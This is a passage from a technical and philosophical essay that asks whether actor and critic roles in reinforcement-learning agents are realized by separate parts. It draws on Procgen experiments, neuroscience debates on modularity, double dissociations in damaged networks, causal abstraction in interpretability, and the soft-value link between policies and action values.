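Cobbe and colleagues found the opposite in the same Procgen games. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that had separate policy and value networks, and called sharing critical. Raileanu and Fergus describe the separate version as drastically worse in training, with no sign of progress on many games. Garcin and colleagues cite Cobbe and colleagues as evidence that separation helps, but that is true only of PPG, in which value prediction still trains the policy network.

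Differences in training may explain part of the conflict, since a value function benefits from more passes over the data than a policy does. If Cobbe and colleagues trained both of their separate PPO networks for the same three passes as the shared one, the critic may have had too little training. The nine passes in Garcin and colleagues' experiment would have fixed that.

Raileanu and Fergus have a different explanation. The actor's gradients are noisy and often carry little signal, so an actor learning from images benefits from the steadier gradients of value prediction. They kept the networks separate but trained the policy network to predict advantages, which depend less than values on how much of a level is left. They also trained it so that another network couldn't tell from its features which of two frames came first. The combination gave the best Procgen results at the time. But when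 Garcin and colleagues added advantage prediction to their own separate actors, performance didn't noticeably change.

The variety of the data also matters. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) reports that PPG's success depends on varied data and on limits to how far the policy changes, rather than on extra value training or infrequent auxiliary phases. Garcin and colleagues repeated the experiment on data variety and found that teaching the policy network to predict value improved play only with large, varied batches. They infer that such batches favor value features that hold across levels. PPG's actor keeps 76% of the available level information, compared with 52% for PPO's, and still plays better, so an actor that keeps more level information isn't always worse.

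Whichever design performs better, its success doesn't settle how many components a shared agent has, any more than gradient conflict does.

### Specialization inside a shared trunk

A shared trunk has only one set of activations, so an investigator can't compare an actor trunk with a critic trunk and has to look for a division within the shared trunk instead.

Such divisions can arise without anyone designing them. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) studied networks that recognize faces and objects. Networks trained on objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa. A network trained on both tasks developed separate systems for them. Other visual categories produced the same effect to varying degrees.

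The result makes it plausible that a trunk trained to choose and evaluate could also develop units specialized for each task. But faces and objects are different kinds of input, while an actor and a critic with a shared trunk respond to the same input at every step. Training on different tasks also doesn't always produce specialized units. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks (networks that feed their activations back into themselves) trained to remember two independent streams of information. Their units responded to a mix of both streams unless training also reduced the mutual information between two groups of units.

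Even a network that starts out divided may not specialize. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two modules of 25 units each and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could have recognized its own digit and sent the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

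Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that were present. For two equal modules, a standard measure of structural separation is

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which reaches 0.5 when there are no connections between them. At $Q = 0.4$, the modules have only about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Even above this level of separation, each module usually carried a good deal of information about the other's digit. Strong specialization appeared only when there were hardly any connections left.

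Modules were more likely to specialize when the two digits varied independently, when resources were scarce, and when the modules received separate inputs. Independence mattered because information about one digit also reveals much about the other when the two are closely related. Separate inputs helped a great deal. When both modules received both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize both.

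A typical actor and critic don't fit these conditions well, because they receive the same observation, their jobs are related, and the trunk may be large enough for both. The evidence from these small networks gives little reason to expect a shared trunk to split neatly into actor units and critic units. Béna and Goodman add that they could have missed specialized structures spread across both modules, because they measured only the two they built.

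Specialization can also change while a network runs. In the same experiments, well-connected modules often specialized at first, then lost that specialization once they exchanged information. An agent with a recurrent trunk might likewise have a clear division at one moment and not at the next, so a single measurement could mislead.

Some recent designs avoid the question by assigning the shared part to the actor. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), the critic reads the actor's memory of past observations along with the state of the environment. A stop-gradient keeps the value loss from changing the memory, so only the actor's loss trains it. Training therefore doesn't push the memory to store information just because it helps the critic predict value.

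### Burnston's case against separate parts

Looking for specialized units may be a mistake. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston criticizes the idea that each step of a mental process has its own physical part and that the causal links between the parts match the links between the steps. Burnston calls this algorithmic homuncularism and finds it in Shea's theory of representation, among others. Treating the actor-critic diagram as a map of the brain makes the same assumption.

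Burnston's main example is an experiment in which monkeys watched a field of moving colored dots. A cue told them whether to respond to the direction of motion or to the dominant color, and they answered by looking left or right. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, color, cue and choice, so the researchers couldn't sort them into a motion group and a color group. Instead, they described the activity of the whole population as a point moving through an abstract space, with an axis each for motion, color, cue and choice. Motion and color both affected the population whatever the cue, but only the relevant one reliably moved the point toward a particular choice.

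A second example is even closer to the actor-critic problem. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex seem to represent the value of the option an animal chooses, and one model of decision-making treats this as a separate step. When monkeys weighed rewards against costs in an experiment, activity across the population rose faster if the chosen option was more valuable. Once the researchers accounted for how fast it rose, chosen value no longer helped explain the cells' responses. The chosen-value signal was apparently a by-product of how the whole population reached its choice. But the same analysis did not explain away the signals for the values of the individual options.

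Shea had already discussed the dot experiment and divided the system into two vehicles, which are the physical states or patterns that carry information. One represents the context, and the other varies along two dimensions, motion and color. Burnston objects that the data would fit three vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions, equally well. Shea answers that merging the context with the rest would hide how the system performs the task. Burnston thinks this shows at most that the division is useful to researchers, not that the brain has those parts.

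A defender of Shea could instead treat the whole population as one step in a larger process. Burnston replies that mixed responses are common throughout the brain, so the same problem would arise at the larger scale, and the most interesting processing would remain unexplained. The defense works better for an artificial agent, which does have a trunk followed by two heads. But it treats the trunk as a single step, so it can't show that choosing and evaluating are separate within it.

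Burnston still allows for distinct vehicles, even ones that use all the same cells. On Burnston's alternative account, a system has distinct vehicles for two contents if changes in each have distinct effects on the system's dynamics, and those effects help it perform its task. Agent B could meet this standard, even though both of its activations serve both outputs, but agent C could not.

This suggests that the argument counts against there being separate actor units and critic units, but not against there being a distinct actor and critic. A head that computes a weighted sum responds to a direction in activation space, whether or not that direction lines up with any particular unit.

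But an investigator has to decide which directions to look for. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists look for signals that match a variable they have already chosen, then revise the signal, its supposed content and its supposed function together. *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* agrees that the search has to start from such a variable. Garcin and colleagues similarly began with four quantities that actors and critics might be expected to encode. Their results show how the two networks differ on these quantities, but someone who didn't know what a critic was for would not have known to measure them.

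### The informational criterion

The measurements suggest a criterion: two roles have distinct realizers if the activations that serve one carry different information from those that serve the other, in ways that fit the roles. By this criterion, the actor and critic in separate PPO networks have distinct realizers, as expected. They could also have distinct realizers in a shared trunk, if it keeps the two kinds of information in different directions.

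Information about value doesn't distinguish critics from actors very well. The table gives the percentage of the available information that three networks kept in Procgen, all from PPO agents with separate trunks.

| Network | Value | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor | 90% | 52% | 100% |
| Ordinary critic | 94% | 88% | 86% |
| Actor trained with MICo | 99% | 85% | 88% |

The ordinary actor keeps almost as much information about value as the critic. A network can hold the kind of information a critic holds without serving as one. An actor trained with MICo resembles a critic on all three measures, but it still chooses the agent's actions and produces no value estimates.

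Raw images are an even clearer counterexample. An image of the screen contains at least as much information about value as any layer computed from it, because processing can't add information about the game. But the image doesn't evaluate the situation, so containing that information isn't enough to make something a critic.

Information in the trunk's activations can also come from the input rather than from anything the trunk learned. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a shared trunk to pick up objects with a simulated robot arm. After training, situations with similar rewards had similar activations, as one might expect if the trunk had learned to evaluate. But an untrained trunk with random weights showed much the same pattern when its input was a compressed code that another network had learned from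 images, though not when its input was raw images. A fair test therefore has to compare the trained trunk with an untrained one given the same input.

The heads may not use even the information that the trunk has learned. Suppose agents A and C have identical trunks, in which $z_1$ tracks the better direction to move and $z_2$ tracks the expected return. Agent A's heads read the two activations separately, while both of agent C's heads read only the sum $z_1 + z_2$. Any measurement of the trunk gives the same result for both agents, and a researcher could recover the expected return from either. But none of agent C's outputs separates the expected return from the better direction to move.

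A defender could instead measure the information in the heads' outputs, but this test can give the wrong answer. In agent C, the preference determines the value estimate exactly, which seems to show that there is only one component. Yet an agent with two separate networks can give a similar result in the column of three squares. If it always moves down, its values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so anyone who knows the value estimate knows which square the agent is in, and therefore what its actor will do. This is possible because the world has only three squares, even though the two networks share nothing.

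## Step four: test whether one role can be changed without the other

Agents A and C looked alike in step three because recordings show what a trunk carries, not how the heads use it. An investigator can tell the two agents apart by changing the activations and observing how both outputs respond. Raising $z_2$ in agent A changes only the value estimate, whereas the value estimate in agent C can't change alone because it is always twice the preference.

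Psychologists worked out the logic of such experiments to divide mental processes into parts. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, Sternberg (2001) counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if they are separately modifiable, meaning that each can change while the other stays the same. This criterion resembles the functional discreteness of beliefs, but it applies to processes such as choosing and evaluating and doesn't require them to use different units.

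### Two factors and four findings

The evidence for separate modifiability comes from two factors, F and G, which are things an experimenter can vary. Nobody can observe a process directly, so the experimenter also needs a measure of each one. For choosing and evaluating, the experimenter has to find that:

1. F changes the measure of choosing.
2. F does not change the measure of evaluating.
3. G changes the measure of evaluating.
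4. G does not change the measure of choosing.

Sternberg explains why the first two findings aren't enough. The measure of evaluating might stay the same under F only because it is insensitive. For example, if the measure were duration, F could change the process without changing how long it takes. Finding 3 makes this less likely by showing that the measure can change. Finding 4 is necessary because the other three don't show that evaluating can change by itself.

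A standard example is a task in which people try to detect a faint signal. Making the signal stronger should affect how well they sense it, while changing the rewards for right and wrong answers should affect how readily they report it.

Sometimes an experimenter gets only three of the findings, because G changes one process but F changes both. Sternberg suggests calling this partial modularity, since we would expect it if one process influences the other but not vice versa. Dreamer 4's world model and actor fit this description, because the actor depends on the world model's activations, which don't depend on the actor.

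An agent with three roles needs a test for each pair. Suppose one factor changes the actor and critic but not the world model, another changes the critic and world model but not the actor, and a third changes the actor and world model but not the critic. Every pair then passes. But an investigator who treated the actor and critic as a single role would find that all three factors changed that role, and so would have no evidence that the world model can change without it.

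### Testing an agent

The investigator first chooses a measure for each role. The value estimate is an obvious measure of evaluating, and the agent's preference between actions is the safest measure of choosing. The action itself is a poor measure because the agent may become much less inclined to go left and still go left. Action probabilities are better, but they barely change near certainty. If the agent's preference for left over right falls from 10 to 9, the probability of left falls by less than 0.0001.

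The next step is to change some activations, run the rest of the network as usual and record both outputs. Sternberg warns against concluding that a measure is unchanged just because the data are too imprecise to reveal a change. An investigator should therefore decide in advance how small a difference counts as no change, and check that the test could detect a larger one. The investigator must also check whether the agent could have the altered activations in ordinary use.

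Suppose a trunk ends in three activations, $h = (2, 1, 0.5)$. The value estimate is $h_1 + h_2$, and the preference for left over right is $h_1 + h_3$. The logistic function turns the preference into the probability of going left.

| Change | Activations | Value | Preference | P(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0.5) | 3 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Remove $h_1$ | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| F: lower $h_1$ by 1, raise $h_2$ by 1 | (1, 2, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
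| G: raise $h_2$ by 1 | (2, 2, 0.5) | 4 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| F and G together | (1, 3, 0.5) | 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

F changes only the agent's choice and G changes only its evaluation, so all four findings hold. They also hold in combination, because F has the same effect whether or not the investigator also applies G. An investigator who only removed $h_1$ would see both outputs change, and might conclude that the agent can't choose differently without evaluating differently.

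A fully shared trunk can therefore pass the test. Here $h_2$ and $h_3$ each feed only one head, but a trunk can pass without such activations, as agent B does.

### Why the bare test is too easy

The trouble, as with the earlier trunk of 256 activations, is that nearly any two heads would pass. If the value estimate is $w \cdot h$ and the preference is $u \cdot h$, where $w$ and $u$ are lists of weights, then moving the activations in the direction

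$$d = u - \frac{u \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

leaves the value estimate unchanged. It changes the preference unless $u$ is a multiple of $w$, as in agent C. In the example, $w = (1, 1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 0, 1)$, so $d = (0.5, -0.5, 1)$. Adding $d$ to the activations keeps the value at 3 and raises the preference from 2.5 to 4. Swapping $u$ and $w$ in the formula gives a direction that changes only the value.

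An investigator can instead ask how separable the outputs are. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $u$, a change that holds the value fixed can still move the preference $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as far as an unrestricted change of the same size could. That is 87% as far in the example, where $\rho = 0.5$, but only 14% as far when $\rho = 0.99$.

This score is useful for detecting heads that are nearly copies of each other. But two heads with random weights on 256 activations will usually be almost perpendicular, so they will score close to 100% even though neither chooses or evaluates anything. An untrained agent could easily outscore a trained one. The test can show that two outputs are separable only if other evidence has already established that they perform the two roles.

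### Realistic states, later effects and stability

One repair is to allow only activations that occur in states the agent visits. Suppose the agent in the example only has activations such as (2, 1, 0.5), (4, 2, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.25), which are all multiples of one another. The value is then always 1.2 times the preference. The activations (1, 2, 0.5) would give a different ratio, but this agent never has them. In practice, the agent is much more like agent C than the table suggests.

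The assembly-line agent from step three would pass this stricter test if its trunk encoded both the verdict on the current part and the number of parts left. Across the states the agent visits, each of these varies while the other stays the same.

But the restriction can be too strict. Recall the agent that always moves down in the column of three squares, and suppose its actor and critic are separate networks. An investigator could give the critic the activations it has in the top square while the actor keeps those it has in the bottom one. Each network would be in a state it often visits, but the two states would never occur together in ordinary use. If the test banned such pairs, the agent would fail it even though its actor and critic are plainly separate. The test could allow them by judging each network's activations separately, but in a shared trunk nobody knows in advance which activations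 to group together.

Another repair is to check how the change affects later learning. In the example, suppose the agent goes left, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with a value of 2.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the temporal-difference error is $\delta = 1 + 2.25 - 3 = 0.25$, so training makes going left more likely. If the investigator had applied G, which raises the value from 3 to 4 without changing the agent's present choice, the error would have been −0.75 and training would have made going left less likely.

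Checking for later effects is much like the earlier requirement that an output help explain what the agent does. It excludes idle heads, but once training ends it also excludes most value heads.

Later effects are also a problem for the definition of a module. Sternberg says that separate modifiability generally rules out one module influencing another, but a critic influences its actor by design. We can resolve this by distinguishing an operation from the information it works on, because one process can supply another with information without changing how the other handles it. Here the information is $\delta$, and the operation is the rule that adjusts the policy in proportion to $\delta$. A different value estimate changes $\delta$ but not the rule.

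The separation should also hold across situations. Sternberg asks for invariance at every level of the other factor within a reasonable range, so that a coincidence isn't mistaken for separation. Such coincidences are likely in networks. Suppose the preference depends on a unit that outputs $\max(0, k - 1)$, where $k$ is an earlier activation. Raising $k$ from 0 to 0.5 doesn't affect the preference, because the unit stays at zero. In a state where $k$ is already 1, the same increase changes the preference. Testing only the first state would lead us to conclude wrongly that an intervention on $k$ is selective.

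These repairs make a positive result more informative, but none of them justifies a particular cutoff. An agent might pass the test in 95% of the states it visits, and the definition of separate modifiability doesn't specify whether that is enough.

### Why one measure is not enough

Some experiments have only one measure, such as how long people take to answer or how many points an agent scores, and both processes contribute to it. Even if F and G each change that measure by an amount that doesn't depend on the other, this alone doesn't show that they affect different modules.

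*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011), a reply to a later paper by Sternberg, argues that this inference is backward. A single module may produce additive effects, just as two may. In one experiment, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. Their response times depended on whether the number appeared as a numeral or a word and on how far it was from the target, and the two effects were additive. A single process that responded to a weighted sum of the two factors would give the same result. If the process is nonlinear, it can even produce effects that reverse direction from one condition to another.

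Two measures are much more informative. If both reflect a single process, and each always rises or always falls as that process's output rises, then plotting one measure against the other must give a curve that never changes direction. Henson describes two patterns that break this rule. One is Sternberg's pattern of selective effects. The other is a reversed association, in which both measures move the same way between two conditions and then move in opposite ways between the next two. The three-unit agent shows a reversed association across these states:

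| Activations | Value | P(left) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.82 |
| (2, 1, 0.5) | 3 | 0.92 |
| (1, 3, 0.5) | 4 | 0.82 |

Agent C can never produce this pattern because its value and its probability of moving down always rise and fall together, even though the logistic function makes the relation between them a curve. This test improves on checking for proportional weights because it also detects when two heads output the same quantity on differently curved scales.

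Henson adds that in a network of connected modules, a reversed association shows only that there are at least two modules somewhere at or upstream of the points of measurement. In an agent with a shared trunk, the difference may lie entirely in the heads. Suppose the trunk outputs a single number, which takes the values 1, 2 and 3. The value head passes it on unchanged, and an actor head with a hidden layer turns it into preferences of 1, 2 and 1. This is a reversed association, even though the trunk outputs only one quantity. Changing that number to change the preference would also change the value, so the agent would fail Sternberg's test at the trunk.

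How many modules we count also depends on the level of description. Neighboring patches of the auditory cortex can respond best to different tones, and Henson accepts that they could show a reversed association. They could be described as two modules or as parts of one module for detecting pitch. Similarly, two value heads with different discount factors might separate cleanly under every test so far, yet most engineers would say that both have the same role, evaluation.

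### Double dissociations in damaged networks

Damage is a cruder way to change one function without another, but it often provides the only evidence available about people. In a double dissociation, one patient can do one task but not another, and a second patient shows the reverse. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives an example from reading. The patient KT could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. The patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists took such cases as evidence for separate modules, one that stores words and one that applies pronunciation rules.

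Two patients with opposite deficits are necessary because a single patient may fail one task only because it is harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to a damaged knee that prevents running but not walking, although both depend on the knee. Slight damage to an agent's trunk could mislead an investigator in the same way. It might ruin the value estimates but leave the same action ranked first, because choosing the best action tolerates small errors.

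Even a double dissociation between two patients doesn't prove that there are separate modules. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that this step is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on what other explanations are available. Neural networks have supplied some alternative explanations.

David Plaut provided the best-known case in 1995. As Bullinaria describes it, Plaut's network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and those meanings to pronunciations. Extra "clean-up" units helped it settle on the right meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on the clean-up units. Cutting connections from the spelling units mainly harmed performance on abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed performance on concrete words, even though the network had no component dedicated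 to either kind of word. Malharin and colleagues add that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, with one layer of units for spelling, one for meaning and none in between. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more, so even this simple network had developed some division of labor.

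These dissociations are milder than the ones in KT and WB, because the damage usually impaired reading of both kinds of word, one more than the other. Random damage should produce a few cases on each side. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this point about another network with a single mechanism, attributing its apparent double dissociations to the two tails of a bell curve. An investigator who disabled thousands of random sets of trunk units could likewise find one set that mainly hurt choosing and another that mainly hurt evaluating. A consistent effect, like that of damaging the connections among the meaning units, is better evidence of specialization than a pair of extreme cases.

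Network size also matters. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks with 16 hidden units to copy eight-digit binary strings, but to flip the last three digits of a minority of them. In one network, removing a single connection caused errors on 50% of these exceptions and 0.4% of the regular strings. Removing another connection caused errors on 41.5% of the regular strings and none of the exceptions. Neither connection performed an identifiable function, although the result looks like a striking double dissociation. It arose because the network was so small that single connections had large effects.

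According to Bullinaria, the double dissociations disappeared when the pair moved to larger networks in 1995. Only one pattern remained, in which damage impaired exception words before regular ones. Regular words reinforce one another during training, so a network learns them sooner and more securely, and they survive more damage. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding effects caused only by a network's small size can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. He sees no conflict with Plaut's result, because Plaut damaged two places that contribute differently to the two kinds of word. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call those places modules.

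But there were exceptions even in larger networks. Bullinaria later trained a network with 100 hidden units on irregular items that appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones. Slight damage mainly hurt the regular items, while heavy damage mainly hurt the irregular ones. Carefully chosen amounts of damage therefore produced a strong double dissociation, even though the network spread its processing over all its units.

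A double dissociation is therefore neither sufficient for separate components nor necessary for separate modifiability. Removing either activation from agent B changes both its outputs, so disabling units one at a time would never reveal that its preference and its value can change independently. Chater concludes that double dissociation fails as a general principle for discovering modules, but that patterns of damage can still rule out models that can't reproduce them. For an artificial agent, damage is most useful for ruling out models, since an investigator can also make finer changes than a neurologist could.

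### Parts that belong to a mechanism

Separate modifiability shows whether two roles can vary independently, but it doesn't identify the parts that belong to each. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a rule for identifying those parts, which he calls mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part. For example, a neuroscientist might disable a brain region and find that a rat gets lost in a maze, then put a healthy rat in the maze and find that the region becomes more active.

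In the three-unit agent, an investigator could change each activation and see which output responds, then show the agent more or less promising situations and see which activations respond. If all the relevant activations respond, the mechanism for evaluating contains $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the mechanism for choosing contains $h_1$ and $h_3$. Under this rule, the two roles therefore have overlapping realizers, which fits the fact that removing $h_1$ disturbs both.

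The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter found a problem in the second half of the rule. To test whether one thing affects another, an intervention on the first must not change the second by a separate route. But an activity consists of what its parts do. If the value head stays the same, nobody can raise the value from 3 to 4 without changing $h_1$ or $h_2$ in the same act. Showing the agent a more promising situation doesn't avoid the problem. The new situation changes the activations, and the value changes with them, so the experiment shows how the parts respond to the situation rather than to the evaluation.

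Baumgartner and Gebharter propose treating the problem as evidence. If experimenters try many ways of changing an activity and always change some of the suspected parts too, the best explanation may be that these really are its parts. This keeps much of the rule, but a single pair of experiments can no longer show that something is a part.

Their objection also applies to the three-unit example. Removing $h_1$ lowers the value and makes the agent less likely to go left because both outputs depend on $h_1$. Neither output affects the other, so the result is not evidence that the lower value caused the change in the agent's choice.

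### Causal abstraction

Computer scientists have a more formal way to test whether a network contains the parts of a simpler model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network uses. The investigator writes down a simple model with a few variables, and a map from the network's activations to those variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines the model as an interpretation of the network if intervening on the network and then applying the map always gives the same result as applying the map and then making the matching intervention on the model.

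For the three-unit agent, the simple model could have two independent variables, the value $V$ and the preference $L$. The map sends the activations (2, 1, 0.5) to $V = 3$ and $L = 2.5$. Setting $V$ to 4 in the model leaves $L$ at 2.5. The matching change in the network moves the activations to (2, 2, 0.5), which the map sends to $V = 4$ and $L = 2.5$. Both procedures give the same result, so the claim that the agent has separately modifiable roles can be stated as a claim about the map.

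Researchers often take the new setting of a variable from another input. They run the network on both inputs, replace the part of the first run's activations that supposedly encodes the variable with the same part from the second run, and check whether the output matches the simple model's prediction. The percentage of matches is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

To carry out such a swap, the map has to specify what stays fixed, because two maps can give the same readings of $V$ and $L$ but different ways to change them. Suppose an investigator wants to lower $V$ from 3 to 1 while keeping $L$ at 2.5. Holding $h_1$ fixed gives the activations (2, −1, 0.5), while holding $h_2$ fixed gives (0, 1, 2.5). Both produce the intended outputs, but if the trunk's last layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as many do, the agent could never have the first set of activations.

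### Too many maps

In 2025, two groups showed that a successful map may establish little. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that could each compute XOR alone. On average, each subnetwork had about 536 consistent interpretations as a circuit of logic gates. They also searched the network for places where each of two XOR algorithms could be running. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 ways in total.

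When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, though many remained. This is mildly encouraging for shared trunks, since an agent that has to choose, evaluate and predict allows fewer explanations than an agent with a single job.

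*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. The key assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations contain a complete record of the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use this record to run the algorithm itself, without the network running it, and then select activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

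The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right person's name. Their most complex maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to a perfect fit only on fully trained models.

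For actors and critics, this generalizes the earlier problem with random heads. A flexible map can find separate variables for choosing and evaluating in almost any trunk, trained or not. But agent C is an exception, because the theorem also assumes that, at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each output the algorithm requires, and no setting of agent C's trunk gives a value of 4 with a preference of 2.5.

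Maps can also hide a separation. Suppose an agent has two separate networks, and a model of it has one variable, which stands for everything the agent has worked out about its situation. A map that combines the activations of both networks into that variable will fit the model perfectly. A two-variable model would also be correct, but it would include a distinction that the one-variable model leaves out. A good fit to a model with one component is therefore no evidence against there being two.

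### Restricting the maps

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. A map that only selects individual units can't introduce an algorithm of its own, but it will miss agent B, whose preference and value each depend on both activations. Linear maps can handle agent B but will miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some things this way. They call the choice of maps a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

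*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map before the results are known. Its method keeps some activations, discards the rest, and has an intervention on the simple model act on exactly the activations it kept. Because the map isn't learned, it can't be fitted to the desired answer. Like any map that selects units, it works well if the roles line up with units and poorly if they are spread across them.

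Other proposals keep the learned map but require more evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's activations, or give a causal reason for ignoring some of them. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because an explanation with one more unit might describe a completely different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues point to older debates about probes, small models trained to read information out of a network. In that work, researchers tried to correct for how much a probe could memorize, or reported its accuracy together with its complexity. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy, as in step three, is an easy check of this kind.

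Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. If the aim is to predict and control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. An engineer who wants to lower an agent's value estimates without affecting its behavior needs only one intervention that works. But one working intervention isn't enough to support a theory that places desires in the critic, because two maps that work equally well could place the desire in different parts of the trunk.

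An actor and a critic are easier to test in one respect than the algorithms in these experiments. At the trunk's last layer, the value head's weights specify how to read the value, and the actor head's weights specify how to read the policy. The investigator still has to choose realistic interventions, but can't invent the variables. Earlier layers have no heads of their own, so an investigator who wants to know where choosing and evaluating begin to separate has to choose a map from activations to variables, and the answer may depend on that choice.

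## Step five: check whether one component is already implied by another

Step four compared two outputs of the same agent, but some agents produce only one and derive the other from it by a fixed calculation. DQN (deep Q-network), an early method for learning Atari games, is the simplest example. Its network computes an action value $Q(s,a)$ for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, except when it acts randomly during training to explore. DQN is the limiting case of sharing because it has no actor parameters, whereas an actor with a shared trunk has at least a small head of its own.

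DQN turns situations into actions, so it would be too quick to conclude that it has no actor. B can be derived from A if someone who knows A can calculate B by a known rule. For a state in the agent to play role B, the agent itself must produce B, and B must affect what the agent does or learns. DQN's choice of action meets both conditions. The average of its action values meets only the first, because anyone could calculate it but the agent never uses it.

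Another possible criterion, based on derivability, is that two roles have separate realizers only if neither role's output can be derived from the other's. This handles some cases that the structural criterion got wrong. A head that reports the value estimate in cents no longer counts as a second critic, and agent C, with its two proportional outputs, has one realizer.

But sometimes only one component can be derived from the other. DQN's action values determine its policy, but many different sets of action values give the same policy. In the earlier column of three squares, doubling the exit reward changes the values but not the policy. The two roles can even pass the test in step four. Suppose the action values for left and right are 2 and 1, so the agent's estimate for the state is 2, the higher of the two. Swapping them changes the action but not the estimate, while adding 1 to both raises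 the estimate to 3 but doesn't change the action. However, the action can't change unless at least one action value does.

The rule also has to hold because of how the agent works. In the column world, you can infer an agent's action from its value estimate even if its actor and critic are separate networks, but only because the world has just three squares. DQN's rule of choosing the action with the highest estimated value holds for any weights and in any world.

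### Soft policies and soft values

Many methods reward an agent for keeping its behavior varied as well as for earning reward. The added term is the entropy of the policy multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$. The best policy is then a smoothed version of DQN's rule, called a softmax, and the value of a state becomes a soft value:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}}, \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\alpha}.$$

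With a temperature of 1 and action values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the first action 73% of the time, and the soft value is 2.31. Other action values can lead to the same policy.

| Action values | Temperature | Policy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | 2.31 |
| (102, 101) | 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | 102.31 |
| (4, 2) | 2 | (0.73, 0.27) | 4.63 |

Combining the two formulas gives

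$$\alpha \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage, with the soft value in place of the ordinary one. So if we know the temperature, we can derive the advantages from the policy and the policy from the advantages. If evaluating just meant measuring how much better one action is than another, this agent's actor would already be an evaluator.

The policy doesn't determine the level of the action values, which is one number per state. A critic needs that number to compute the temporal-difference error $\delta$. If every value were 100 too high, $\delta$ would be 10 too low at a discount factor of 0.9, but the policy would be the same.

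Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that agents with action values usually get their policies from them by taking the highest-valued action or applying a softmax. But if an agent has separate policy and value heads, training may push them toward the softmax relation without enforcing it. The Go experiment in step two is a reason for caution, because using one head for both policy and value ruined the agent's play.

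### Reading a reward off a language model

Direct preference optimization applies the same mathematics to language models. It trains a model on pairs of answers to a prompt, given which answer in each pair people preferred. The usual approach first trains a reward model on such comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, called the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula for the best policy under that approach and solves it for the reward:

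$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

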